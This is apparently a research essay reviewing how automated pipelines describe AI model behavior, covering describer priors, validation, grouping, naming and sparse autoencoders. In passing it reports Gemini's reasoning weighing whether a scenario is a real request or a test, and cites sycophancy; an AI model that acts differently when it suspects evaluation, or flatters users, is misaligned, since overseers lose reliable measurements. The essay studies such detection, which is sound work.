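A describer sometimes fails to name something because it can't distinguish it from similar things. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) reports that a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model could not produce distinct descriptions for different tangrams. A larger vocabulary wouldn't have helped, because the model could barely tell the figures apart. The researchers addressed this by retraining only the part of the model that processes images.

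### Behaviors with no compact description

Some habits don't have a short description in any vocabulary. For example, a target model might add a question to its lists on some topics and not on others, with accidents of training determining the result separately for each of 100 topics. There are 2<sup>100</sup> possible habits of this kind, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>20</sup> strings of five words, nearly all of them gibberish. Even if every string named a different habit, fewer than one habit in ten billion would have a name. An accurate description of the others would have to list the topics.

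A new word for such a habit would let researchers refer to the list without repeating it, much as doctors use the name of a syndrome. But a reader new to the word would still have to learn the list.

Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. The rule is short, but a person can't tell by reading an answer whether it qualifies. Gemma met the criterion 67% of the time when the prompt used the trained word and 28% of the time when it gave five examples instead, so the word clearly conveyed something that the examples did not.

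For simpler behaviors, examples can largely replace a definition. When Hewitt and colleagues explained a made-up word to Gemini 2.5 Flash with ten examples and no definition, the model closed 96% of the gap on average, although the small Gemma closed only 46%. A describer that can't put a behavior into words could attach ten example outputs to its vague label, and a capable reader might infer the behavior from them.

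### Good groups with bad names

Research on images examines naming more directly. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning*, built a system that sorts the same photographs by what people are doing, where they are or what mood they are in. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. For each way of sorting, the researchers gave the system 16 example images from each of half the categories, and it had to discover the other half.

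The names came from ChatGPT. The researchers gave it the names of the known categories and asked which others the collection was likely to include. Their system then gave each group of images the candidate name whose embedding best matched them. ChatGPT never saw the photographs, so its list was in effect a no-data baseline. The images could only affect which name on the list each group received.

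The names for actions, which are familiar to CLIP, were mostly right or close. "Cooking" became "preparing a meal" and "gardening" became "weeding a garden". Moods are less familiar to CLIP, and "relaxed" became "admiring" while "focused" became "explorative". Yet the system had sorted the images in these two new moods with 87.4% accuracy (its average over five different choices of example images was 77.4%), so it had found roughly the right groups but given them the wrong names.

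The system also mislabeled common activities. It labeled a group of images of people cutting vegetables "climbing", and a group of images of people sending text messages "shaking hands". When Wang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's list with 700 action names from an existing video collection, the labels became "cutting apple" and "texting". At least some of the errors therefore came from the list of names and not from the grouping. Errors with numbers had a different cause. The system labeled images of eight objects "19", even though "eight" is a common word, because CLIP is poor at counting.

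This evidence applies only partly to text. The mood result comes from two categories, and CLIP can only choose from the names it receives, while a language model can read the outputs and write a new sentence about them. The closest parallel is a text pipeline that makes the describer choose from a fixed set of behaviors. It could group together every list whose seventh item is a question and still label the group "engaging tone". A describer that is free to write a full sentence could name the pattern, but only if it notices which item the question is in.

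## Do describers report what is in the data or what they expected to find?

Researchers have tested whether describers rely on the data by taking the data away and by planting a known behavior, though mostly on tasks simpler than describing how an AI model behaves.

### Describers that read internal activity

Some describers work from a model's internal activity instead of its outputs. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Both copy numbers from inside the target model into a second language model, which answers a question about them in ordinary words. *Patchscopes* copies the numbers for a single word or word fragment. *Latent Interpretation Tuning* (LIT) copies the numbers for the whole input and uses a second model that has been further trained to answer questions about them.

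Earlier work had tested both methods on simple facts. For example, the target model processes a text about the United States, and the describer has to name the currency. The test covers six kinds of fact, including which sport an athlete plays and which company makes a product. Li and colleagues added a control in which the same language model got the original text and the question but none of the target model's activity.

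With Llama 3.1 8B as both target model and describer, LIT and the control, which saw only the text, both averaged 64% correct answers, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, LIT scored 61%, Patchscopes 27% and the control 68%.

People use these methods to learn what a model is doing with a text, so a describer of activity should beat the control. Li and colleagues suspected that the describer might be recovering the text from the activity and then answering from its own knowledge. To test whether this was possible, they trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activity and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. That Llama also averaged 64%, so LIT's score is not evidence that it does more than this, though LIT may work differently.

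Well-known facts can't settle where an answer came from, because both models know them. So the researchers taught the target model about imaginary people, each with a country, a favorite sport and four other details, and made three versions of the data:

- In the first version, the details fit the name, so a person's name was a clue to their country and favorite food.
- In the second, the researchers shuffled the details among the people.
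- In the third, they made up the details as well as the people.

LIT named the right country 72% of the time in the first version, 3% in the second and 0% in the third. Patchscopes also scored 0% on every kind of detail in the third version, although the target model had learned them. On the shuffled data, Patchscopes got about a quarter of the sports and board games right, but it produces many answers to each question and gets credit if any of them is correct, and the number of possible sports is limited. The most informative result comes from the shuffled data, where the describer's answers matched the original details better than the ones the target model had learned, apparently because it had guessed from the names.

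In two more experiments, Li and colleagues taught the describer made-up facts. When they also taught the facts to the target model, accuracy over the six kinds of detail averaged 24% for LIT and 35% for Patchscopes. When they taught only the describer, the averages were 27% and 37%, although the target model's activity couldn't have contained the answers. Whether the target model knew the facts made no real difference to what the describer reported about it.

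These were small models answering factual questions, and Li and colleagues still consider the approach promising. Describing behavior is also easier in one respect, because a describer can read text outputs directly but has to learn to read another model's internal activity. A describer of behavior also doesn't need to beat a control that sees the text, since the text is what it is supposed to describe, so the tie at 64% has no direct equivalent. The result with shuffled data is more worrying, because a describer that can't interpret the data may give a fluent answer from its prior, and nothing in the wording will show that it is a guess.

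### Guessing without the texts

The equivalent control for text is to withhold the text. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes this control in a larger comparison of methods for explaining outcomes, such as why one tweet gets more retweets than another. One method, a no-data baseline, gives the describer only a description of the task. Some of the data sets are real. In the synthetic ones, a hidden rule decides the outcome, such as which students a college admits, so the researchers know what a describer should find.

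They score the synthetic tasks with a discovery rate:

discovery rate = share of true features named × accuracy of the stated relationships

If the rule is that students with an A in math are admitted, a describer gets credit for the first part by mentioning math grades and for the second by saying that an A leads to admission. The table gives the range across four describers, averaged over easy and hard tasks.

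| What the describer had | True features named | Accuracy of relationships | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 49–71% | 17–29% | 14–24% |
| One look at labeled examples | 79–82% | 35–37% | 29–31% |
| Examples, with repeated correction of its hypotheses | 68–82% | 22–25% | 18–21% |
| Examples, with new hypotheses whenever the old ones failed | 93–98% | 43–48% | 41–46% |

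The describers named roughly half to two-thirds of the true features without reading any examples. Some guesses were easy, such as grades in a task about college admissions, and the judge counted a match if a hypothesis shared any feature with the true rule. For the tasks on elections and personality, a language model wrote the planted features, and another language model could easily think of ones like "champions gun rights".

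The relationships were harder to guess. In the election task, random numbers determined which features went with which party, so knowledge of politics was little help. AI behavior is probably similar. A describer can come up with "hedging" without reading any outputs, but it would have to read them to report that the newer of two models hedges less than the older one, but only on medical questions.

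Describers don't always make good use of the examples they are given. With repeated correction, two of the four describers scored lower than they had with no data. In a task on marine ecosystems, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.5% without data and 50% with the method that was best overall. The true rule was that a place gets more sunlight when the water is clearer, particularly when there are fewer clouds. A model could plausibly guess such a rule, but Liu and colleagues found the relationships in this task hard to score, so the gap may not mean much.

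Nobody knows the true rule for the real data sets, so Liu and colleagues measured how accurately a model predicted new outcomes using the hypotheses. With hypotheses written without seeing the data, accuracy was 62% to 63%, about the same as with no hypotheses (60% to 67%). With hypotheses from the best method that used only the data, it was 70% to 78%. On questions like which headline gets more clicks, then, the describers' expectations added almost nothing to accuracy, but reading the examples improved it considerably.

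However, reading the examples did not make the hypotheses seem much more novel. GPT-4o rated their novelty from 1 to 5, where 3 means moderately novel. The blind hypotheses averaged between 2.1 and 2.6, depending on the describer, and those from the same data-only method averaged between 2.5 and 2.7. These ratings are weak evidence because nobody checked them against human ratings, but they are consistent with a describer using the data mainly to choose among familiar ideas.

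### Rules that contradict expectations

On the simplest synthetic tasks in HypoBench, with one relevant feature and no noise, the best describer had a discovery rate of 93.8%. When the rule combined many conditions, the best rate was 38.8%. The rate for that describer, a version of DeepSeek-R1, also fell to about 40% when the data contained either wrong outcomes or irrelevant features.

In the paper's February 2026 revision, OpenAI's o3 saw all the training examples at once and named 99% of the true features, but got only 52% of the relationships right. All the models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. I expect the order of difficulty to change less than the scores.

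Liu and colleagues also reversed the admissions rules so that, for example, students with an F in math were admitted. When the rules were simple, every describer except GPT-4o-mini still found them. When the rules were complicated, the average discovery rate fell below 15% for all four. Adding many irrelevant features reduced Qwen's rate to 0%.

A strong expectation is probably not the whole explanation, because an ideal reader would overcome one quickly. Suppose a reader thinks that "an A gets you in" is 1,000 times as likely as "an F gets you in", and that 10% of the recorded outcomes are wrong. Each example that fits the F rule multiplies that rule's odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each one that fits the A rule divides them by 9. If the F rule is true, the two rules become equally likely after about four examples on average, or about 20 if 30% of the outcomes are wrong.

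The describers worked through about 200 examples, which is plenty for a simple rule, and most of them did find the simple inverted rules. A complicated rule leaves fewer examples for each condition. A more basic problem is that the calculation assumes the reader has both rules in mind from the start. A describer that never thinks of "an F gets you in" can't judge it more likely, however many examples it reads.

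### Planted personas

Pope and colleagues ran a recovery test that is much closer to describing AI behavior. They instructed one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone interested in acquiring wealth, and gave another copy no such instruction. They asked both copies whether they would say various statements, which were grouped by trait into 36 groups, and set aside the group about the trait in the instruction. For each of the other 35 groups, GPT-5 read answers from both copies and proposed one difference.

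They planted each of the 36 traits in turn and did four runs per trait. Another model judged whether a validated description named the planted trait. As mentioned earlier, there was a match in every run, and the trait turned up in 65% of the groups on average. The judge seems reliable enough, since it agreed with two human raters 83% and 77% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 77% of the time.

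This is good evidence that the describer was reading the answers, since a random pick from the 36 traits would have been right only about 3% of the time. But the traits were often obvious from the answers. For example, when asked about same-gender attraction, the copy with the Hindu persona brought up the Vedas and Puranas, and GPT-5 reported that the copy answered "through a Hindu-dharma lens".

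The test provides much less evidence about behaviors without names. Pope and colleagues chose 36 traits from a published list of 135 that were concrete enough to show up in free text. Every one has a common name or a short description, and GPT-5 had surely seen them all before. The test therefore shows that a describer can pick the right familiar concept out of many. To describe the seventh-item habit, it would have to put together a description it had never seen.

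A describer that noticed a question in every seventh item could also reasonably have left this pattern out, because the prompt asked for differences in content and meaning more than in style or formatting. That emphasis is sensible for a study of values and personality.

Even among named traits, the describer recovered the wish to influence the world in 88% of groups but opposition to LGBTQ rights in only 10%. Pope and colleagues think Gemini tended to avoid playing the second role, so there was little of the trait to find. Other traits, such as support for gun rights, appeared only when the statements touched on a related subject. A habit that appears only in long lists would presumably be just as easy to miss with prompts that didn't produce long lists.

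Validation caught few of these failures. Almost 99% of the groups produced a description that passed, but only 65% produced one that named the trait. About 12 descriptions in each run of 35 passed but missed the trait. Most of these named something related but less specific.

This can happen because a vague description is still very good at telling the models apart, though slightly worse than one that names the trait. In validation, Pope and colleagues measure a description by its *AUC*, the probability that the judge gives a higher score to a random answer from the right model than to one from the other (0.5 is chance). Descriptions that named the trait had an average AUC of 0.96, and those that didn't had 0.90.

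### When there is little to find

For the Llama model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 differences proposed on personality prompts passed validation. But the retrained model did differ from the original when the prompts were unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, where an average of 10 out of 50 proposals passed. According to these proposals, the retrained model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong. The effect was weak, with an average AUC of 0.59, and the number of proposals that passed depended on the judge. Averaged over three collections of prompts, the original judge passed 3.3 proposals per collection, while two other models used as judges passed 0.7 and 0.3.

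The null result therefore shows that validation can reject a long list of plausible statements, but the two models may still behave differently on personality prompts. With 400 ratings per description, a difference needed an AUC of roughly 0.6 to pass under a strict threshold, so a weaker one could have gone undetected. The models might also have differed in some way that none of the 135 proposals mentioned.

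### Naming groups of customer questions

*GLEAN* (Zou, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could name categories that people had already defined. It used public collections of short texts, such as questions from customers of an online bank. The system learned some of the categories from labeled examples and had to discover the others. After the system grouped the texts, GPT-4o-mini read the ten closest to the center of each group, along with the names of a few known categories, and wrote a name and short description for the group.

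The paper's headline figure for this step is 77% coverage of all the categories, including the half that the system started with. It is therefore not the share of unknown categories that the model named correctly. When the system started with only a tenth of the categories, coverage was 58%.

The scoring is also lenient. Software matches each description to the true category with the most similar embedding, however poor the match. Coverage is the share of true categories that receive at least one match. If *K* descriptions fell on *K* categories at random, the expected coverage would be

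1 − (1 − 1/*K*)<sup>*K*</sup>

which is about 63% when *K* is large. So 77% is only moderately better than random matching, and 58% is worse, which means that the descriptions bunched together on some categories and left others out.

In a more informative comparison from the same paper, coverage fell from 58% to 23% when GPT-4o-mini read ten random texts from each group instead of the ten most central. The model and instructions were the same, so the names depended on the texts.

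The official names may well have been in GPT-4o-mini's training data, since the collections date from 2015 to 2020 and are freely available. The results can't rule this out. But the model hardly needed to remember the names to produce close matches. Given five questions about adding money by card, it produced "top_up_by_card", which is close to the official category "topping_up_by_card", but most people would have come up with something similar.

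GPT-4o-mini did less well with a finer distinction. It gave the name "exchange_rate_issue" to a group that mixed two separate categories, complaints about the exchange rate on cash withdrawals and complaints about the rate on card payments. The name is accurate, but a bank couldn't use it to tell which of its two systems was at fault.

### What validation cannot add

In all these pipelines, the describer proposes categories and the validation step can only remove them. If the describer reports flattery out of habit and the outputs contain none, a check on fresh outputs should catch the mistake. But if the describer never mentions something unexpected, such as the seventh item, validation can't add it.

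The size of the problem depends on how often a describer proposes the right category. Let *p* be the chance that it does so for one group of outputs, and *s* the chance that a true category passes validation. If the groups are independent, the chance of finding the category at least once in *n* groups is

1 − (1 − *ps*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 65%, as in the persona test, and the validation step passes every true category, at least one success in 35 groups is practically certain, so "at least one match in every run" is an easier standard to meet than it sounds. If *p* is 1%, the chance is about 30%, and if *p* is 0.1%, it is about 3%. A perfect validation step can't raise these numbers, and a stricter one lowers *s*. The groups also aren't really independent, because the same describer reads all of them and is likely to overlook the same things each time.

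Researchers can't see this loss in the results, because a list of validated categories looks the same whether the describer caught everything or missed the strangest behavior in the data. Experimenters can detect misses by planting behaviors for the describer to find, but so far they have mostly planted behaviors that already had names.

To encourage more varied proposals, Pope and colleagues' pipeline has an option to periodically summarize the differences already found and tell the describer to look for others. This should help once the describer has used up the obvious categories, though the same model still proposes the next ones.

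The best method in HypoBench instead generates new hypotheses when the existing ones make wrong predictions. It found 93% to 98% of the true features, compared with 79% to 82% for a single look at the examples. Wrong predictions are a good sign that something is missing from the list, but a vague label can prevent them. If "engaging tone" is enough for a judge to tell two models apart, the judge makes few mistakes, and the describer has no reason to look at the seventh item.

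## At which steps do strange outputs get familiar labels?

A describer may overlook the seventh item, but the other steps of a pipeline can lose it too. The project on Google's Gemini transcripts is a good example because its researchers were looking for novel behaviors and published their instructions. They took 100,000 chats and split each one into the user's messages, Gemini's private reasoning and its answers. After the usual notes, grouping and naming, a model rated how interesting each group was.

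Some of the groups would interest developers, such as those where Gemini's reasoning tracked how many tokens (words and word fragments) it could still write, discussed whether a scenario was real or a role-play, or got stuck in endless loops. But this was a short exploratory project, and the researchers didn't compare different versions of any step. Most of the evidence on the separate steps comes from social science, where researchers have long given each passage of an interview a short label, called a *code*. Many now use language models to do this.

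### Choosing the prompts

In the Gemini project, users had already written the prompts, but researchers who compare two models usually have to choose the prompts themselves, and their choice limits what a describer can report. When Pope and colleagues ask a model whether it would say statements about 135 traits, it mostly agrees or disagrees and gives reasons, so even an unbiased describer would report values and personality.

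The prompts mattered a great deal for the Llama model with ten edited facts. About 41 of 135 proposed differences passed validation with the trait statements, compared with 37 of 50 with unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers grouped the two sets of prompts differently. The Wikipedia sentences also produced the report about entertainers as political figures, which a team that used only the trait statements would have been less likely to see.

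Pope and colleagues also cut answers off after 112 tokens to save memory and money. That is roughly 80 words of English, so few lists would reach a seventh item.

### Instructing the describer

The Gemini researchers gave their describer 23 sample features and warned it not to anchor on them. A few are odd, such as "Talks about apples". Others are standard topics in AI safety, including sycophancy (flattering users or giving in to them) and evaluation awareness (signs that a model suspects a test).

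The describer was also instructed to avoid features that would apply to only a few examples, and this may matter more than the samples. It read one piece of one transcript at a time, so it could not count how often a feature occurred and could only go by what AI models usually do. That would favor reporting flattery over a question in the seventh item of a single list, which could look like an accident. This is an inference from the instructions, and nobody has tested it.

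Nobody has tested the effect of the sample features either, since the researchers didn't run the prompt without them. The closest experiment is in *TopicGPT* (2023), which has GPT-4 propose topics for a collection of US bills using a prompt with two example topics. With three more examples, GPT-4 proposed 123 topics instead of 79, and the match with human labels fell from 0.57 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. But shuffling the bills while keeping the original two examples also raised the number of topics, to 118, with a match of 0.55. The extra examples may therefore explain little of the increase in topics. *TopicGPT* leaves testing a prompt with no examples to future work.

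*Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with and without examples. Six small open models wrote codes for passages that experts had already coded. A single example brought five models' codes closer to the experts' (for Llama 3, from 0.67 to 0.75 on a measure of similar meaning) and made no real difference to the sixth. Further examples helped some models and hurt others. With five examples, the model Vicuna scored about the same as it had with none. The example may mainly have shown the models how short a code should be. The scores measure only closeness to the experts' codes, so they can't show whether a model was copying ideas from the examples.

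Leaving out examples can also cause problems. In *Addressing Topic Granularity and Hallucination in Large Language Models for Topic Modelling* (2024), models given a deliberately misleading prompt invented topics more often when it contained no sample topics. The average rate of invented topics was then 8%, but only 1% for GPT.

*Prompt Engineering for Large Language Model-assisted Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2025) reports that social scientists who use models to find themes have mostly given them one example or none. The paper suggests having the model write "three new and creative examples" and then follow them. That may help with interviews, but it would be a poor way to find unfamiliar AI behavior, because the examples would come from the describing model's own prior.

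It isn't clear how much asking for novelty helps. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that on invention tasks, telling models to "think outside the box" made their ideas consistently but only moderately more novel. The models still converged on familiar solutions.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, had more success by changing how the model generated ideas. When they asked GPT-4o for ten fitness products, its early ideas constrained the later ones. If it began with a smart device, it tended to keep proposing products with sensors. They then had the model write short titles, revise them to differ more from each other, and only then expand them. When they also gave each session the point of view of a different ordinary person, the ideas became more diverse than those of human participants.

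Gemini's describer may have done something similar, since its instructions suggested brainstorming many features and choosing the best. Deng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people borrowed from examples after being told not to, so the warning about anchoring may not have been enough. But inventing a product is a different task from describing a text, and a more varied list of labels may not be more accurate.

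### Are a model's labels more generic than a person's?

If describers favor familiar labels, their codes for interviews should be more generic than those of human coders. The evidence for this is mixed.

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) summarizes the most unfavorable result, which is from a study by Jennings and colleagues. GPT-4 wrote its own codes for transcripts from medical education. Of these, 31% matched human codes, 26% were reasonable alternatives and 42% were unreasonable. When GPT-4o instead applied a codebook that people had written, it agreed with them 96% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, and an unreasonable code may be wrong without being generic.

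Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*. Seven patients had discussed a proposed AI health tool for about two hours. A panel of researchers agreed on 14 codes for the discussion, and then two other people and three AI systems coded it without seeing the panel's codes. A researcher scored how well each set of codes matched the panel's on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5 and the higher-scoring person both averaged 4.07, while Claude 4 Sonnet and the other person both averaged 3.64.

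The models and the human coders still differed in content. On support between patients, the models mostly restated what people had said, while the coders inferred more. The models also brought up AI more often, even for remarks that had little to do with it. Hill and colleagues suggest that the models may have been repeating patterns from existing public discussion, and they expect more "template" interpretations on topics that are rare in training data. AI behavior that nobody has described would be such a topic, but their study covered only one conversation on one widely discussed subject.

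In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), four evaluators chose between human and model codes without knowing which were which, and preferred the model's in 58 of 95 choices. They called the model's codes concise and specific, and some of the human codes broad or generic. But in a smaller test by Parfenova and colleagues, with 15 sentences, experts often rated other people's codes above the models', even when a model's code was closer to the agreed answer.

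A familiar label can also be correct when a human coder has left it out. In *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reported a "Health care heroes" theme. A describer with a strong prior would very likely offer this theme without reading the newspaper. The human coder had deliberately left it out after working on related material, but later acknowledged that it was in the articles.

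A model's omissions may matter more than the wording of its labels. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), GPT-4o picked out 56% of the excerpts that human coders had selected. A version with an added knowledge base picked out 29%, almost all of which the first version had also found. Neither validation nor the later steps can add what the describer missed.

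### Grouping and naming

Grouping descriptions by embedding can combine different things because the describer used similar words for them. Deng and colleagues give two examples from their fitness experiment. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because the model had given both sensors, tracking and a companion app. Two human suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37 because people had phrased them differently. These examples are hand-picked, but they point to a problem for descriptions of AI behavior. If a describer calls many different habits "engaging", those habits will look alike in the embeddings.

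The five-word labels in the Gemini project had to capture the "common theme" of 100 features, so following the instructions meant dropping unusual details that appeared in only a few features. The label "Boxed Final Answer Formatting" is exact enough to check, but "Exploration Mode Awareness and Logic" doesn't make clear what Gemini did.

Short labels also tend to omit the conditions under which a behavior occurs. The researchers tried to predict the groups found in Gemini's reasoning and answers from the features of the user's messages, and mostly failed. They succeeded only in obvious cases, such as predicting answers about web error codes after users had mentioned programming interfaces. The failure may have several causes, because they used a simple prediction method and a strict measure. But Holtzman and colleagues treat a behavior as a rule that predicts outputs from inputs, and by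 that standard most of these labels don't yet describe behaviors.

Familiar labels also have the drawback that people use them for different things. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers apply "sycophancy" to agreeing with a user's false claim, to excessive praise and to withholding criticism. A developer would fix each of these problems differently. If a describer finds an unusual form of one of them and calls it "sycophancy", the label is correct, but readers can't tell from it that the describer found something unusual.

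How much detail the labels keep also depends on which model writes them. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) gave eight models the same workplace interviews and asked each for a codebook with at most 30 codes per subject. GPT-4.1 wrote 15 codes on average and DeepSeek v4-pro wrote 25. For remarks about workload, Claude Opus 4.8's codes included separate ones for working hours, the causes of the workload, and protected time and recovery. GPT-4.1 had three workload codes, none specifically about hours or recovery.

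Each model wrote only one codebook per subject, so some of the variation may be chance, and no human analysis shows which codebook was best. Still, the study shows that consistency is a poor safeguard, because a model can apply its codes consistently and have no code for a distinction that another model would make. When a model applied its own codebook three times, agreement across the runs averaged 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the model (1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

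### Merging the names

The clearest evidence of lost detail comes from merging. Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026), in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, had Mistral 7B, a small open model, analyze interviews about Danish family life between the 1950s and the 1970s. The model first wrote codes, then combined them as follows:

1. It proposed themes from 12 codes chosen at random.
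2. It took the other codes one by one, and either put each into an existing theme or set it aside.
3. Whenever 20 codes had piled up, it looked at 12 of them and could add a theme, but only for a pattern that the existing themes didn't cover.

The model ended with 10 themes, and a human analyst who worked on the same interviews ended with 19. The model's themes contained an average of 47 codes, while the analyst's contained 21. The model's largest theme had 148 codes, and the analyst's largest had 54. The model had somewhat more codes to sort, about 467 compared with 395, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

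One of the model's themes, "Struggles in Education", included the codes "economic hardship" and "limited access to child healthcare". The codes were specific enough, but the merging step put them under a heading where readers wouldn't expect them. Jeldtoft and Yousef suspect that this step tended to add later codes to early themes, which is plausible given the procedure, but they didn't test it. A larger model might merge codes more accurately, and another analyst might have used fewer themes.

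*Reflecting on LLM Support in Reflexive Thematic Analysis* describes similar trouble with a model's analysis of interviews about work in operating rooms. When asked for themes, the model summarized topics and often merged them inappropriately. The researchers suggest that each further prompt may take the result further from the interviews. That would be a concern for any pipeline in which models summarize other models' summaries.

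Some pipelines drop rare categories on purpose. TopicGPT's refinement step merges similar topics and removes infrequent ones, which cut the topics for US bills from 79 to 24. This made the list much tidier but also removed "Culture", a correct topic that applied to only 23 of 32,661 bills. GPT-4 was given 1,000 bills, and a random sample of that size would contain fewer than one "Culture" bill on average, below the removal threshold of ten.

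Codebook scoring can also encourage familiar labels. *LOGOS* (2025), a system that builds codebooks automatically, scores a codebook higher when a larger share of its codes is used. A code for a rare behavior lowers the score whenever that behavior doesn't turn up.

A simple precaution is to keep what doesn't fit. Tamme and colleagues add a code for relevant passages that no other code covers, and Jeldtoft and Yousef keep a record of the codes their model couldn't place. They treat these unplaced codes as ones that may have little support in the data, but the codes would be a good place to start looking for new categories.

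### Selecting what people will see

Pope and colleagues point out that selecting descriptions by whether they help a judge tell two models apart favors those that combine several traits. One of their descriptions attributes narrative asides, sweeping claims, contradictions and occasional approval of harmful statements to one model, and step-by-step reasoning, ethical limits and transparency to the other. A description like this can be kept even if parts of it are inaccurate.

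An invented calculation shows how a vague bundle can beat an exact description. Suppose that any one of three vague traits, such as warmth, lets a judge tell two models apart with an AUC of 0.64. If the traits are independent and the judge's scores follow a normal distribution, a description that names all three has

AUC = Φ(*d*√3 / √2) = 0.73

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *d* = 0.5 is the gap between the two models on one trait, in standard deviations. Now suppose that a question in the seventh item occurs in 10% of one model's answers and never in the other's. The exact description identifies the model perfectly in those answers and is no help in the rest, so

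AUC = 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55

Pope and colleagues used 120 ratings per description in one comparison. With that many ratings, a strict threshold is about 0.68, so the bundle passes but the exact description does not. The exact description would need about 1,500 ratings to pass.

Pope and colleagues partly deal with the bundles by having GPT-5 split the validated descriptions into recurring themes, but they don't validate the themes. They also produce a short list for readers. To make it, they group descriptions that a judge scores alike, discard the less typical half of each group, and keep the remaining description in each group that best separates the models. An unusual description is unlikely to make this list, though it stays in the full results.

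The Gemini researchers had a model rate the groups instead. They gave it ten groups at a time, with a few examples from each, and asked it to score how interesting each group would be to a safety researcher, from 1 to 100. The model could easily treat this as a request for known safety concerns. For example, "considers whether the scenario is real" is obviously relevant to safety, but a question in every seventh item looks like a matter of style, even if it comes from a fault in training that has other effects.

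This is conjecture, since the researchers didn't compare the ratings with human ratings. They published groups from the middle and bottom of the ranking too, and thought many of these also described coherent behavior. They left out groups about idiosyncratic parts of Gemini's reasoning, presumably for confidentiality, so people removed some of the strangest material themselves.

### The seventh item, step by step

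The table shows what happens to the seventh-item habit at each step of a pipeline like the one for Gemini. The numbers are invented, and the target model shows the habit in every list that is long enough.

| Step | What happens | What remains of the position |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,000 of 100,000 answers contain a list of at least seven items | Visible in 5,000 answers |
| Notes | The describer mentions a question in 1,000 of these answers, and says where it is in 50 | 50 notes |
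| Grouping | The 1,000 notes join 9,000 others about questions to the user | 50 of 10,000 notes |
| Naming | A model reads 100 of the notes and writes "Asks users engaging questions" | Half a note on average |
| Merging | The group joins others under "Engaging conversational style" | Nothing |
| Ranking | The rater gives the group a low score for safety interest | Nothing |

The describer loses 99% of the evidence when it writes its notes, before any grouping begins, because it reads each answer separately and has little reason to mention the position. The naming step then has a 61% chance of drawing a sample in which no note mentions the position. If a note does mention it, the namer should still ignore it, because it isn't the common theme.

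Yet 50 notes about a seventh item are far too many to be a coincidence. A namer could still find the habit if it read all 10,000 notes and had to list details that recur in a small minority of them. Once the group is labeled "Engaging conversational style", an analyst could find the habit only by going back to the notes or the original answers, and the label gives no reason to do that.

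## Does it help to find patterns first and name them afterwards?

Researchers can use software to find patterns across all the answers and ask a language model only to name them, instead of having a describer read one answer at a time. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which learns its latents from text without anyone specifying beforehand what they should track.

### Known and unknown concepts

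Two large evaluations in 2025 made many researchers pessimistic about sparse autoencoders, and an interpretability team at Google DeepMind said it would give them lower priority. Peng and colleagues argue that both evaluations covered only tasks where the researcher already knows the concept.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier that used latents did no better than one that used the model's internal activity directly. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including just asking a language model, detected them better than latents did. Prompting was also better than adjusting a latent at making a model bring up a chosen subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

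Peng and colleagues think there are basic reasons for these losses. An autoencoder copies the model's activity imperfectly, so its latents contain less information than the original. Developers also train chat models to follow instructions, so asking for the bridge works well.

The situation changes when the goal is to discover the concept. Researchers can prompt a language model to check whether a headline mentions dogs, but it is much harder to have it list every concept in 10,000 headlines and identify the ones that correlate with clicks. An autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts, from which researchers can choose using ordinary statistics.

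Mistakes also do less harm in this kind of work than in a detection task, where each miss is a wrong answer. If a latent misses half the headlines that fit its label, a researcher can have a judge look for the labeled concept in the headlines instead of relying on the latent, then test whether the concept goes with clicks.

Some researchers may think that the most important problems, such as making a model less sycophantic, involve known concepts, so the usefulness of autoencoders for discovery is no reason to study them more. Peng and colleagues reply that many fields have open questions about unknown concepts, including which undesirable behaviors language models have. Other researchers may find the division between discovering concepts and working with known ones too neat, and Peng and colleagues accept that autoencoders might turn out to be good at both.

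Some evidence already supports the second view. Jiang and colleagues searched a collection for texts in which a model is stuck in a repetitive loop, a known concept. Ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the autoencoder returned a text that repeated itself.

The division fits the results, but Peng and colleagues drew it after the results were known. The same five people wrote *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), one of the two main successes they cite. A more informative test is to have autoencoders and describers search the same outputs for something unknown.

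### From latents to hypotheses

Jiang and colleagues ran such a test on the answers of several AI models to the same prompts. Their method has six steps:

1. A reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each answer, and the autoencoder converts the reader's activity at each token into latents.
2. For each latent, the software keeps only the highest activation anywhere in the answer. An answer of any length becomes one list of 65,536 numbers, most of them zero.
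3. The software calculates the share of each model's answers in which a latent is active, and subtracts one share from the other. If there are several comparison models, it subtracts the highest share among them.
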